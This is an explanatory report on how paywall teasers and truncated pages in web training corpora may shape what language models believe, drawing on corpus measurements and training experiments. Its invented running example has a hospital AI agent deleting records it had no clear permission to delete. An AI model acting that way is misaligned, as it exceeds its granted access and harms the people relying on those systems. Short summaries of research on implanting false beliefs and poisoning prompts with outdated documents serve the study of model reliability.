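# Effects of truncated headlines and teaser text in web corpora on what language models believe

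## What is teaser text, and what does it mean for a model to believe something?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Most of that text comes from the web. Developers gather billions of pages, reduce them to plain text and train the model on the resulting web corpus. Some news pages in the corpus contain only teaser text, which is an article's headline and opening lines without the rest. The full article is missing because the publisher reserves it for subscribers or puts it on another page, or because software lost part of it while collecting the page or converting it to plain text.

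People who read only headlines can misunderstand an event. Similarly, a language model trained on mainly teasers about an event might repeat their version of it, and reason from that version, when answering many different questions. No published experiment appears to test this directly by training one model on teasers and a matched one on the full articles, then comparing what the two believe. The evidence comes from research on related questions, and how well it applies to teasers depends on how reporters write news and on what "believe" means for a model.

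### How a news article is built

English-language reporters usually present information in descending order of importance, an arrangement journalism teachers call the inverted pyramid. The headline names the event. The lead, which is the first sentence or paragraph, states the main claim, usually including who did what, where and when. The body is everything after the lead, often a paragraph of context followed by quotations, conditions, history and objections. A qualification is a fact in the body that limits or changes what the headline suggests. Qualifications tend to come late because they make little sense before the claim they qualify, and because a thirty-word lead has no room for many of them.

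The following article is invented. It concerns an AI agent, meaning a language model that operates software on someone's behalf.

> Hospital AI agent deletes 40,000 patient records
>
> An AI agent at a regional hospital deleted 40,000 patient records on Tuesday night, according to an internal memo. Staff found the loss on Wednesday morning, when a routine check returned no results. The hospital has switched off the agent and opened an inquiry into how it got permission to delete files.
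>
> Subscribe to continue reading this article. Already a subscriber? Log in here. New readers can start a free trial today.

The headline and opening have 60 words, followed by a 20-word subscription notice. Subscribers can read the full 600-word article. In the sixth paragraph, the reporter adds that the records were copies in a test database. Two days later, the newspaper corrects the number of records the agent deleted from 40,000 to 4,000. A reader who stops at the subscription notice will probably think a hospital has lost its patients' files.

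Sixty words is a realistic length for a teaser. In 2017, when Google stopped requiring subscription sites to give search users free articles, it described the usual free sample as the first few sentences, or 50 to 100 words. Google's *Flexible Sampling general guidance* still recommends showing the lead above the paywall, partly because it makes readers curious about how the article continues. It also advises publishers who want to keep the body out of the browser not to send it there. A crawler that arrives at such a page as an ordinary visitor would receive only the lead and the paywall notice.

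News Co/Lab's *Fixing our mistakes, in public* (2020) drew on about 20 newsroom policies. Every outlet it monitored explained corrections at the bottom of the article. Most outlets corrected mistakes within 24 hours, and nearly all the corrections came within a week. Some policies also allow notes at the top. The Concord Monitor describes notes in either position, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Correction policy* puts them at the end unless a supervisor judges the error serious enough for the top. Editors generally also fix the wrong words in place, so the hospital headline would change to 4,000, while the note giving the earlier figure would sit below the paywall. A crawler that visited on the first day would keep 40,000, and one that visited on the third day would get the right number with no sign that it had been corrected.

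According to *Due Prominence in Digital Media*, a guide from the British press regulator IPSO, an inaccurate headline may call for a standalone correction because more readers see the headline than the text under it. This helps human readers, but in a corpus the correction is a separate document that may not appear alongside the article it corrects.

Outright corrections are only a small part of how news articles change. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) compared 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets. In an article's early versions, editors typically reworked about 20% of the sentences and added another 10%. At outlets known for breaking news, the median time to an update was under two hours. Additions and edits were more common near the beginning of an article, and deletions near the end. Since revisions reach the opening as well as the body, a teaser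 that a crawler stores late may be quite accurate, while one from the first hour may be the least reliable text the newspaper published on the subject.

### From web page to trained model

Web pages go through several steps before a model is trained on them. A crawler visits web addresses and stores the HTML that each site sends back. Text extraction turns the HTML into plain text and is meant to discard menus, advertisements and notices, but it can miss some, such as a 20-word notice about subscribing. Deduplication removes documents or passages that repeat others. A quality filter, either a rule or a trained classifier, then selects which of the remaining documents to keep.

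The next step is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model reads the corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that follows in the corpus more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum, over all positions, of −log P(token | the tokens before it). Nothing in that sum marks a sentence as true or a page as incomplete. If the stored hospital page ends at the subscription notice, paragraph six contributes no terms to the sum.

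The version of a page that enters the corpus depends largely on chance timing. *Dated Data* (2024) examined material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied part of the training data for every model in the study. It found that a 2023 release of Common Crawl held versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. In RedPajama, an open training corpus, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the builders had also included a current copy of the encyclopedia. Old versions often appeared several times. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on RedPajama was best at predicting Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. These were encyclopedia pages, not teasers, and newer corpora may be cleaner. But the same thing would happen with a news page, and the figure of 40,000 would remain in the corpus for years after the newspaper had dropped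 it.

### What counts as a belief

Some researchers object to saying that models believe things. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argued that a bare model only generates statistically likely continuations of word sequences, and has no notion of truth or falsehood because it does not share the world in which people use those words. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) had already conceded that models may not have beliefs in the human sense, and proposed to study properties that one can check, such as whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question and whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it. The paper preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional view, has to be true and justified, which is hard to show for a model. "Belief" also suits this report because the claims of interest may well be false.

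*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four criteria for treating a model's internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use, meaning that the state must affect what the model does.

The most direct evidence that the word earns its place is recent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. For each case they made 16 different requests. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

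logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and the constants a and b belong to the request, not to the case. If a model had no stable view, one number could not reproduce its answers. For highly capable models it largely could. After inferring z from one group of answers, the researchers could predict the others with a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Weaker models did much worse.

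The experiment described each patient or game in the prompt, so it shows that a capable model can hold a coherent view of a case. It doesn't show what the model absorbed in training, which is what matters for teasers. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's view shifts as it reasons, so the belief in one conversation may differ from that of the underlying model.

Based on such tests, a model belief can be defined as a claim that a model asserts, uses in reasoning and keeps when challenged, with no document in the prompt to support it. Beliefs defined this way vary in depth, which researchers have ways to measure. To test for belief in the hospital story, one would first ask the model whether an AI agent has ever deleted patient records. Next, without mentioning the story, one would ask for a risk assessment for a clinic that wants an agent to tidy its database, and see whether the model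 cites the deletion as a precedent. Finally, one would tell the model that no patient lost anything, offer no proof, and see whether it drops the claim. A model that can only complete the headline from its first four words has memorised a string, which does not meet this definition of belief.

### Learning from training, reading from the prompt

The last clause of the definition, about documents in the prompt, excludes many of the news errors people notice in an assistant's answers. A model can take in a document during training, which changes its parameters, or from the prompt, where a user or a search tool has placed it. The model can use a document in the prompt for that answer, but its parameters stay the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the two. Out-of-context learning means acquiring a fact from training documents and using it later,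 when those documents are absent. What a model learns this way lasts because major updates are rare, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, and a released model generally keeps its knowledge cutoff until the next release.

The two routes also differ in what a model can do with the information and in how well the information withstands counterargument. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared learning from the prompt with finetuning (further training on a smaller set of documents) in controlled experiments. Finetuned models struggled with reversed statements and syllogisms, whose conclusions were only implicit in the training data. They did better when the researchers had a model spell out those conclusions from the prompt and added them to the training data. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave a model false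 facts either through instructions in the prompt or by finetuning it on documents that took the facts for granted. Both methods led the model to use the false facts in its work. When a second model argued against them over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned them, while the finetuned model mostly kept them.

A document in the prompt can even make a model answer incorrectly when its training gave it the right answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which medical guidance, law, software or platform policy had reversed, and showed models an authentic but outdated source. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document. One outdated document in the prompt overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers without changing its parameters.

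So if a news assistant retrieves the hospital teaser and tells a user that patients lost their files, it has misread a search snippet at answer time, which is not evidence about the effects of training on teasers. An assistant that retrieves the full, corrected article may also answer correctly while its parameters still hold the first day's version. Measuring what the model believes therefore requires turning the search tool off.

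### Four ways to be wrong about the hospital

If a model has been trained on the first day's teaser but not the rest, its belief about the hospital could go wrong in four ways, each of which requires different questions to detect.

| Distortion | What the model would believe | The fact it lacks | A question that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing qualification | Patients lost their records | The records were copies | Did any patient lose medical information? |
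| Too much certainty | The deletion is an established fact | The first report relied on an internal memo | How good is the evidence for it? |
| Wrong setting | The agent was at work on the hospital's live systems | The database was for testing | Was the agent in real use at the time? |
| Early report never updated | The agent deleted 40,000 records | The newspaper corrected the figure to 4,000 | How many records did it delete? |

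Paragraph six gives two of the missing facts, and either could be true without the other. An agent could delete copies from a live system, causing an accident in real use without harming any patient. A model might therefore be right about the harm but wrong about the setting. The setting matters a good deal for AI incidents because developers deliberately provoke failures in tests, which are different from accidents in a working hospital.

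The closest evidence on missing qualifications concerns news previews on social media. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built a set of 6,000 previews, each a headline with an image, and had two AI models judge whether each preview gave a substantially different impression from the full article. In the test set, 67% of the misleading previews misled by leaving out background or conditions. They usually kept the article's topic but changed what the event seemed to imply. The study can't show how common misleading previews are, because the researchers made half of the set misleading by design and discarded simple announcements. They also did not train a model on previews to see what it would believe.

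Firmer numbers exist for excess certainty, though they come from a narrow source. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018), in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, rated 176 medical news reports from the website of a German physicians' journal. In 137 of them the headline stated flatly that one thing causes another, and in 65 of those 137 the text below made a weaker claim. One headline said that fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular disease and death. Further down, the reporter doubted that fruit alone was responsible, since the people who ate it were privileged in other respects. When a text opened with a causal claim and softened it later, the raters counted the softer version. Some of the 65 may therefore have had opening lines as confident as their headlines, and a teaser taken from those lines would have repeated the overstatement without the later qualification.

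Writers can change this habit. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial that altered the wording of press releases, found that caveats can carry over into news stories and even headlines. In the hospital article, the hedge "according to an internal memo" is in the lead, so it appears in the teaser but would be missing from a front page that lists only headlines.

The uncorrected early report is the distortion that researchers have come closest to observing in models themselves, though they studied changing facts, not news corrections. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) put 18 recurring questions to small open models with a cutoff around 2023, and some of the answers were real but out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2, an older Meta model with a cutoff in September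 2022, who owned the computer brand Dynabook in 2020. It named Toshiba, but the correct answer was Sharp, and ownership had changed before the cutoff. Training data from after a change evidently does not guarantee that a model will give the newer answer.

A model's confidence doesn't reveal such answers either. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models and found that existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness were barely better than chance at identifying facts that had changed since the cutoff. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states did far better, so those states contained some trace of the change. Asking the model how sure it is of the 40,000 would probably not reveal that trace.

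## How much of a training corpus consists of headlines and teasers?

In the most useful measurement, from a web corpus of 200 billion tokens, truncated pages make up 0.9% of the text. These pages are short, so they probably account for a larger share of the documents, perhaps 6%. Content listings, which include the front pages of news sites, make up another 7.9% of the text. These categories mix news teasers with video pages, login screens and product catalogues. Some teasers are also mistaken for complete articles, so the true share of teasers could be lower or higher than these figures.

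### How articles lose their bodies

A paywall removes text most completely when the publisher's server withholds it. In the hospital example, no later step in building the corpus can recover the 540 missing words.

Front pages, section pages and news feeds list each article as a linked headline, often with a sentence below it. The crawler may never follow the link. If it does, the corpus gets the listing and the article as separate documents with nothing to connect them. Aggregators, which collect links to other publishers' stories, add more copies of the headline. A widely reported event can therefore leave many more headlines than articles in a corpus, even if none of the articles is behind a paywall.

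Crawlers also limit the size of the files they download. Common Crawl needs a limit because some addresses, such as those of internet radio stations, send data without end. The limit was 1 MiB, about a million bytes, until March 2025, when Common Crawl raised it to 5 MiB. *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Nagel and Vaughan, 2025) reports that the share of HTML pages cut short fell from 2.2% in the previous crawl to 0.04% in that month's, and the share of PDF files cut short fell from 25.7% to 6.8%.

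Even the old size limit probably produced few teasers, because it usually cut large pages late in the file, unlike a paywall, which cuts even a small page early. The text of a 600-word article takes up about 4,000 bytes, so a news page reaches a million bytes only if it also contains a great deal of code, comments or embedded images. Even then, the article would be lost only if that material came before it in the file.

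Text extraction software can also drop an article's body if it misclassifies the body as a menu or an advertisement, leaving only the headline. Some sites send a nearly empty page and then load the article with a script, a small program that runs in the reader's browser. A crawler that doesn't run scripts will store only the headline and perhaps a one-line description from these sites.

### Paywalls that leave the full text in the page

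A crawler that ignores scripts can also collect more text than an ordinary reader sees. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that many news sites send the full article to everyone, then use a script to hide the text from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that script, so it stores the full article. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes Reisner's estimate that the archive holds millions of articles from news organisations, including The Economist and The New York Times. It adds that publishers have a reason to build their sites this way, since search engines can then index the whole text.

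Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), writing that it does not go behind paywalls, log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. It called several of The Atlantic's claims false and misleading, including the accusation that it had lied to publishers, but it did not discuss paywall scripts. The two accounts of the archive's contents are compatible, because downloading a public page without running its scripts can yield the full article and requires no login or special method.

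A corpus may therefore contain the full text of a subscription article rather than just a teaser. The share that appear as teasers depends on how many publishers cut the text on the server rather than hide it with a script. Reisner estimated the number of full articles, but there is no matching estimate for teasers.

Many websites have blocked crawlers altogether. A site can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl says it obeys. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that the share of the top 1,000 websites blocking OpenAI's crawler rose from 5% in August 2023 to about 36% a year later. By November 2025, Common Crawl's crawler had overtaken OpenAI's as the most widely blocked among those sites.

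Blocking keeps out the whole page, both teaser and body, and affects only future crawls. The New York Times counted at least 16 million records of its content in Common Crawl and asked for their removal in 2023. Reisner still found many Times articles in the archive, and no content file there appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl said it cannot edit its archive files without breaking them. Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides the old copies from its public search tools. Anyone who downloads the archive files can still get the articles.

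The archive would therefore probably have many full articles from large newspapers about older events and fewer about recent ones. More of the coverage of recent events would come from sites that remain open. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, did not think this mattered much. "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites," he told Reisner. He may be right about the claims in headlines, but other sites are less likely to repeat the qualifications. A site that condensed the hospital story into three sentences would report the deletion but could easily leave out the test database.

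Pixel Envy notes that publishers could also turn full articles into teasers by moving their paywalls to the server. It is unknown how far either change has shifted the balance between full articles and teasers. Text can also reach a model without going through Common Crawl, because OpenAI and other developers run their own crawlers.

### What labelled corpora contain

The 0.9% comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced WebOrganizer, a tool for sorting web pages by topic and format. The researchers started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and kept 200 billion after removing noisy and repeated pages. They used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model to assign one of 24 formats to each of 100,000 sample pages, based on the page's web address and text. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 80,000 of these labels and used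 it to label the whole corpus.

Three of the formats could contain teasers.

| Format | Share of tokens | Definition | Other pages it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.9% | Incomplete pages, such as those behind a paywall or login | Video and gallery pages whose text mainly describes the pictures or recordings |
| Content listing | 7.9% | Overviews used for navigation, such as news listings with short snippets | Site maps, search results and product catalogues |
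| News article | 9.0% | Reports on current events by journalists at news organisations | Probably some teasers that look complete |

A page with snippets of several articles counts as a content listing, so the truncated category should mostly contain pages with a single cut-off item. Press releases, editorials and long reads have their own categories.

The 0.9% includes video descriptions and galleries, which makes it too high as an estimate of teasers, but it also leaves out teasers that look complete. The classifier gets no HTML, so it can only use the words to detect that something is missing. If text extraction removes the subscription notice from the hospital page, only a headline and three grammatical sentences remain. A classifier could reasonably label that a short news article, which would add the page to the 9.0%.

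The classifier chose the same format as Llama on 91.8% of test pages, and its accuracy on the worst format was 80.5%. Wettig and colleagues calculated both figures only on the 79% of pages where Llama was at least 75% confident, and the excluded pages may well include those with an uncertain ending. The test also measured agreement with another model rather than with people, who might have chosen differently. Small errors matter a great deal because the truncated category is rare. If the classifier wrongly applied that label to just 0.5% of the remaining text, more than half of the 0.9% it labelled truncated would be mistakes.

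Later projects have checked more directly whether a page is complete. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labelled 23.6 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl releases dated 2013 to 2024, all of which predate the higher size limit. It reuses the WebOrganizer formats and adds a label for missing content. One value of this label, "Truncated Snippets", applies to pages with an obvious ellipsis, an incomplete paragraph or cut-off text. This fits teasers better than the WebOrganizer category does, because a video description does not automatically qualify, but it could still miss a teaser that ends with a full sentence.

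The small model that assigned these labels was not very reliable at spotting missing content. The researchers compared it with two stronger models on 2,017 random pages, using a version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The small model scored 0.48 on missing content and 0.88 on page format. Part of that gap may come from the measure itself. Hojel and colleagues explain that kappa becomes very sensitive to small changes when chance agreement is high, which happens when most pages have the same label.

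The descriptions of these labels don't give the share of pages with each label, but the labels are public, so anyone can count them. Essential AI's released dataset, *Essential-Web*, also has a field that records whether the crawler truncated the file. A count that used both the labels and this field could separate pages that hit the crawler's size limit from pages that were already incomplete when the crawler received them.

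The labels in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) come closer still to identifying teasers. Its models grade a page's content as complete, mostly complete, a fragment or severely degraded, and the instructions give article excerpts and search result snippets as examples of fragments. Other labels identify news reports and pages with under 100 words of real content. A search for fragments of news reports with under 100 words of real content would find something close to news teasers, including the one about the hospital.

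The project has released labels for more than 3 billion documents. Idahl and colleagues report that among German corpora, the lightly curated HPLT 3.0 has more fragments and degraded documents than FineWeb-2. English web pages are harder to assess because the main English set, about 156 million documents, comes entirely from the high-quality part of a corpus called Nemotron-CC. Some of those pages are incomplete too, but a filter had already selected them, so their share of teasers would not apply to the web as a whole.

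### Few tokens, many documents

A teaser has few tokens, so teasers make up a larger share of a corpus's documents than of its text. If truncated pages hold a share s of the tokens, an average document has L tokens and an average truncated page has t, then

share of documents = s × L / t.

Essential-Web has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or about 1,000 tokens per document. WebOrganizer's corpus also comes from Common Crawl, so 1,000 is a reasonable guess for its average too. Truncated pages hold 0.9% of its tokens. If they average 150 tokens (roughly 110 English words), they make up 0.9% × 1,000 / 150, or 6%, of its documents. The 150 is an assumption. An average of 100 tokens would give 9%, and 300 would give 3%.

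The same assumption gives a rough page count. In a corpus of 200 billion tokens, truncated pages would make up 0.9%, or 1.8 billion tokens, which is 12 million pages of 150 tokens each. News articles make up 18 billion tokens. If they average 800 tokens, about the length of the full hospital story, there are roughly 22 million of them. Truncated pages of every kind would then be about half as numerous as news articles but contain a tenth as much text.

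Listings may well contribute more headlines than truncated pages do. Listings hold 15.8 billion tokens, and if a tenth of those were in news entries of 50 tokens each, there would be about 32 million entries. The tenth is a guess, since product catalogues and site maps could take up nearly all of the category. But news entries of that length would match the 12 million truncated pages in number even if they made up only about 4% of the text in listings.

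The token share measures how much of the training text comes from teasers. A model's belief about one event may depend more on how many documents contain a claim and how many qualify it. If the hospital story enters a corpus as ten teasers of 80 tokens each and one full article of 800, the teasers make up half of the text about the event. But the claim that the agent deleted patient records appears eleven times, and the test database appears only once.

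The 6% is an average over the whole corpus, so it is a poor guide to what a model has read about any particular AI incident. If only newspapers with server-side paywalls covered an event, nearly everything the model read about it could be teaser text. If a free news agency story covered it and many sites reprinted the story in full, the model might have read hardly any teaser text about it.

### When truncation removes long documents

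Truncation of PDF files looks more serious when measured in tokens than in files. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. Another project had downloaded complete versions of the files that Common Crawl had cut. The 1 MiB limit had affected 23% of the files, but those files held 63% of the text. The share of text was larger because size limits tend to catch long files, and 3% of the files with any text held half of all the tokens. The 5 MiB limit would still have cut 6% of the files, which held 30% of the text.

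These percentages also differ from WebOrganizer's in what text they include. Foppiano's 63% covers the complete files, including the text beyond the cut. WebOrganizer's 0.9% covers only the text that remained on the truncated pages. If each of those pages had been cut from 800 tokens to 150, their full text would have equalled almost 5% of the corpus.

However, a truncated PDF rarely becomes a teaser. To test how much text a developer could extract from one, Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and ran two common extraction programs on them. On the 1.2 million documents that both programs processed, PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of the text and PDFium 1.4%. On the uncut versions of the same files, their results differed by less than 2%.

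The programs also failed in different ways. PyMuPDF opened almost all the truncated files but found no text in 72% of them, because the page contents lay beyond the cut. PDFium could not open 97% of them, so a developer using it would get some text from only about 3% of the files, compared with about 28% for PyMuPDF. The larger size limit of 5 MiB helps only a little, since PyMuPDF still found no text in 78% of the files that exceeded it.

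Software can usually read a truncated HTML page from the top, so the headline and opening survive, but a truncated PDF is more likely to yield no text. The model learns no misleading headline from a missing file, but it may miss a long investigation report that explained what really happened. Developers can recover some of these files by downloading them again from the original site. Doing so recovered 53.5% of the truncated files for FinePDFs, a large PDF corpus.

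The choice of extraction program may affect ordinary web pages in less obvious ways. WebOrganizer's corpus and Essential-Web both used Resiliparse, so comparing their labels would not show the effect of that choice. A stricter program might remove the subscription notice from the hospital page, making the teaser look like a complete article. A more permissive one might keep a sidebar of other headlines, adding teaser text to pages that every classifier would label as complete.

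## What does a model learn from an article that stops early, and from one that does not?

Training on a teaser teaches a model the article's main claim but nothing about the missing text. Training on the full article should also teach any qualification that comes later. In experiments, though, models often failed to answer questions about facts from late in a document, even after memorising all of it. Cutting an article short may therefore do less harm than it seems to.

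### What the loss leaves out

The loss is the sum of −log P that pretraining minimises. For a full article, it divides into two parts:

loss(article) = loss(opening) + loss(body, given the opening).

The opening of the hospital story has about 80 tokens and the body about 720. A paywall removes the body's part of the sum and leaves the opening's part unchanged. The teaser and the full article therefore train the model equally hard to predict "deleted 40,000 patient records", but only the full article also trains it to predict the sentence about copies in a test database.

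The less a model expects a token, the more training on that token changes the model. If a model that has read the opening gives the word "copies" a probability of 1%, the loss on that word is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A word with a probability of 90% has a loss of only about 0.1. Qualifications often go against what the headline suggests, so paragraph six probably contains some of the most surprising words in the article, and the model could have learned a lot from them.

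A truncated page teaches a model something about format. Developers often put a marker between documents, so a model trained on the teaser learns that this marker, or a subscription notice, can follow three sentences of news. After enough such pages, a capable model might recognise that a notice means text is missing, but it still couldn't learn what that text was.

If someone then asks whether patients lost their records, the model has to rely on other documents or guess. Another newspaper's full report might mention the test database, but that may not be enough. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a particular fact to the pretraining data helped models learn it and removing them hindered it, but neither worked every time.

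Without other documents about the same incident, the model will probably guess from similar stories. Most reports of deleted patient records presumably concern real records, so a model that generalises from them would conclude that patients lost data. A model that had read many accounts of AI agents failing in tests might guess correctly, but the teaser would not show which guess was right.

### When developers split documents

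The closest experiment in pretraining concerns cuts that developers make themselves. Models train on fixed-length sequences, which developers have commonly made by joining all the documents end to end and slicing the result. This splits any document that lies across a boundary. An 800-token article has about a 39% chance of being split if sequences hold 2,048 tokens, and about a 10% chance if they hold 8,192.

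*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this practice with best-fit packing, which splits only documents that are too long for one sequence. It then takes all the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each one in the fullest sequence that still has room for it. This produced at most 0.01% more sequences than joining and slicing. The researchers used each method to train otherwise similar models, with 13 billion parameters for 500 billion tokens of web text and 7 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens of computer code.

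They argue that splitting does harm because later parts of a document often depend on earlier ones. If a program defines a name in one sequence and uses it in the next, the model learns to use undefined names. If a report of an earthquake on Monday morning ends up in a different sequence from its summary, the model learns to write "Monday morning" when nothing in the context supports it.

Ding and colleagues also analysed a toy version of the problem. Each sequence starts with a token X₀ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every later token copies X₀ with probability p, which is more than one half, and otherwise takes the opposite value. A model trained on whole sequences learns to repeat X₀ with probability p. If the training data separates X₀ from the rest, a model can learn only how the later tokens resemble one another, and any two of them agree with probability

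p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.9, this is 0.82. When the first token is 1, the model trained on whole sequences correctly gives the next token a 90% chance of being 1, while the model trained on split sequences gives it 82%. More training data would not close this gap, although it shrinks as the models process more of the sequence.

In the real models, the largest reported improvement was in code. Ding and colleagues counted the generated programs that used an undefined name, which they treated as a form of hallucination. Packing reduced the share of such programs from 9.5% to 4.0% on one set of programming problems, a fall of 58.3%, and from 5.1% to 2.4% on another. These errors concern consistency within a text, so the 58.3% does not measure false beliefs about the world.

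Packing made little difference on questions that a model must answer from memory, which are closer to a test of belief. On trivia questions, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 57.2% with the shorter sequences and from 55.2% to 56.7% with the longer ones. With the shorter sequences, accuracy did not improve on the easier of two sets of science questions, but it rose from 43.9% to 46.7% on the harder set. Ding and colleagues suggested that a model can learn a common fact from another document that was not split, whereas a rare fact may not appear in any such document. An incident at one regional hospital would be a rare fact. The harder set did contain modestly more rare facts than the easier one.

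A split article also differs from a teaser because both of its pieces stay in the training data. One sequence might contain the headline, and another the sentence about the test database without the hospital's name. The model could learn from both, even if it had trouble connecting them. A teaser page contains only the headline and the lead. In the toy version, this would be like training on X₀ alone, where the model would learn nothing about the later tokens.

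Developers have since adopted packing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to fill sequences of 8,192 tokens. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) introduced a variant for further pretraining that can continue a long text across several consecutive sequences. Better packing keeps more of the corpus intact, but it can't restore text that was missing from the corpus to begin with.

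### When a headline goes beyond its lead

An older experiment, *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020), used actual news leads to study models that write a headline for a given text. Researchers commonly trained these models on the Gigaword news collection, giving them only an article's first sentence, about 31 words on average, and having them produce the newspaper's headline.

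The models saw only the opening of each article, which often didn't contain enough information to support the headline. Three people judged 1,000 English headline-article pairs, and a majority found that the first sentence supported the headline in 70.3% of them. The full article supported it in 92.8%. In a Japanese collection, the first three sentences supported 61.4% of headlines and the full article supported 94.2%.

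Models trained on such pairs learned to add details. One model put a rise in home sales "in november", although the article was from August and its first sentence mentioned only a tax credit expiring "this fall". Another placed a shooting in Kashmir when it had happened in southern Egypt. In summarizing a report on rising Tokyo shares, the same model added that the dollar had fallen against the yen. The two tend to happen together, but the report did not mention the dollar. A model with only the hospital teaser could likewise fill in the missing facts with details that usually accompany such a story.

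To reduce these additions, Matsumaru and colleagues trained a classifier to find unsupported headlines and removed 29% of the English training pairs. They then restored the original number of pairs by adding headlines that a model had written for the discarded articles. A human judge read 109 headlines each from models trained on the original and revised data, and the share judged truthful rose from 77% to 85%, a difference of only nine headlines. When the same classifier checked headlines for 10,000 articles, the share it labeled as supported rose from 86% to 94%. Removing the unsupported pairs without replacing them achieved 91.5%, so most of this gain came from the filtering.

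Unlike a pretrained language model, these models were supposed to take every fact from the text in front of them, so adding a detail from memory was an error. In pretraining, a headline usually comes first on the page, so the model has to predict it from what it has already learned. Learning to predict text this way is also how it acquires facts it can later state without a source. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models fill gaps with plausible details, but its rate of 23% untruthful headlines is weak evidence of how often a teaser would lead to a false belief.

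The headlines that went beyond their leads were not necessarily false, either. Most had support further down in the article, and some were only labels, such as the title of a football league table. In the hospital story, by contrast, the lead fully supports the headline, but the qualification missing from the teaser appears in the body and undermines both. A filter that compared headlines with leads would therefore keep the hospital teaser.

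### Facts from late in a document

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found in *Where is the answer?* that models do not learn everything in the documents they read, so a full article is not necessarily better than a teaser. They trained models on the opening summaries of 2,385 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of them too recent for the models to know, repeating each summary about 100 times. They also trained the models on questions and answers about some of the films, to teach them how to answer. They then asked about other films whose summaries the models had read, without showing the text.

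The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 40.9% of questions about the first sentence exactly right, compared with between 6.3% and 11.7% for later sentences. Part of this gap arises because first sentences often give simple facts, such as the director's name, while later ones contain more complicated facts with longer answers. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell less, from 54.0 for the first sentence to 36.4 for the sixth and later ones.

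To separate position from difficulty, the researchers moved the first sentence of every article later in the text, trained a new model on the altered articles and asked it the same questions. Accuracy still fell as the sentence moved back, so position matters even when the fact stays the same.

The proposed cause is that the models learned to produce the fact after a particular run of text, which a question does not supply. The models had memorised the altered articles almost perfectly. Given all the preceding text, their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was close to 1, the value for complete certainty. When the researchers tested the moved sentence without the sentences before it, perplexity rose, and it rose more when the sentence had appeared later in the article. Saito and colleagues call the gap between memorising documents and answering questions about them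 the "perplexity curse". *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) had already examined how the two are related.

In the hospital example, a model trained on the full article might reproduce paragraph six when given the first five, but it might not use that paragraph when asked only whether any patient lost medical information.

Adding noise was the most effective remedy. During training, the researchers replaced a fifth of the input tokens with random ones, while the model still had to predict the original text. This makes any exact run of preceding words a less reliable cue. Shuffling the sentences and randomly blocking some of the model's access to earlier tokens also helped. Training for twice as long mainly improved answers about the beginning of the text.

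A later version of the paper, by Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025), added newer models. The following table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Model | First sentence, ordinary training | Sixth or later, ordinary training | First sentence, with noise | Sixth or later, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 40.9% | 10.7% | 60.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 58.1% | 14.7% | 67.6% | 22.8% |
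| Llama 2, 70B | 65.3% | 22.8% | 70.8% | 36.0% |
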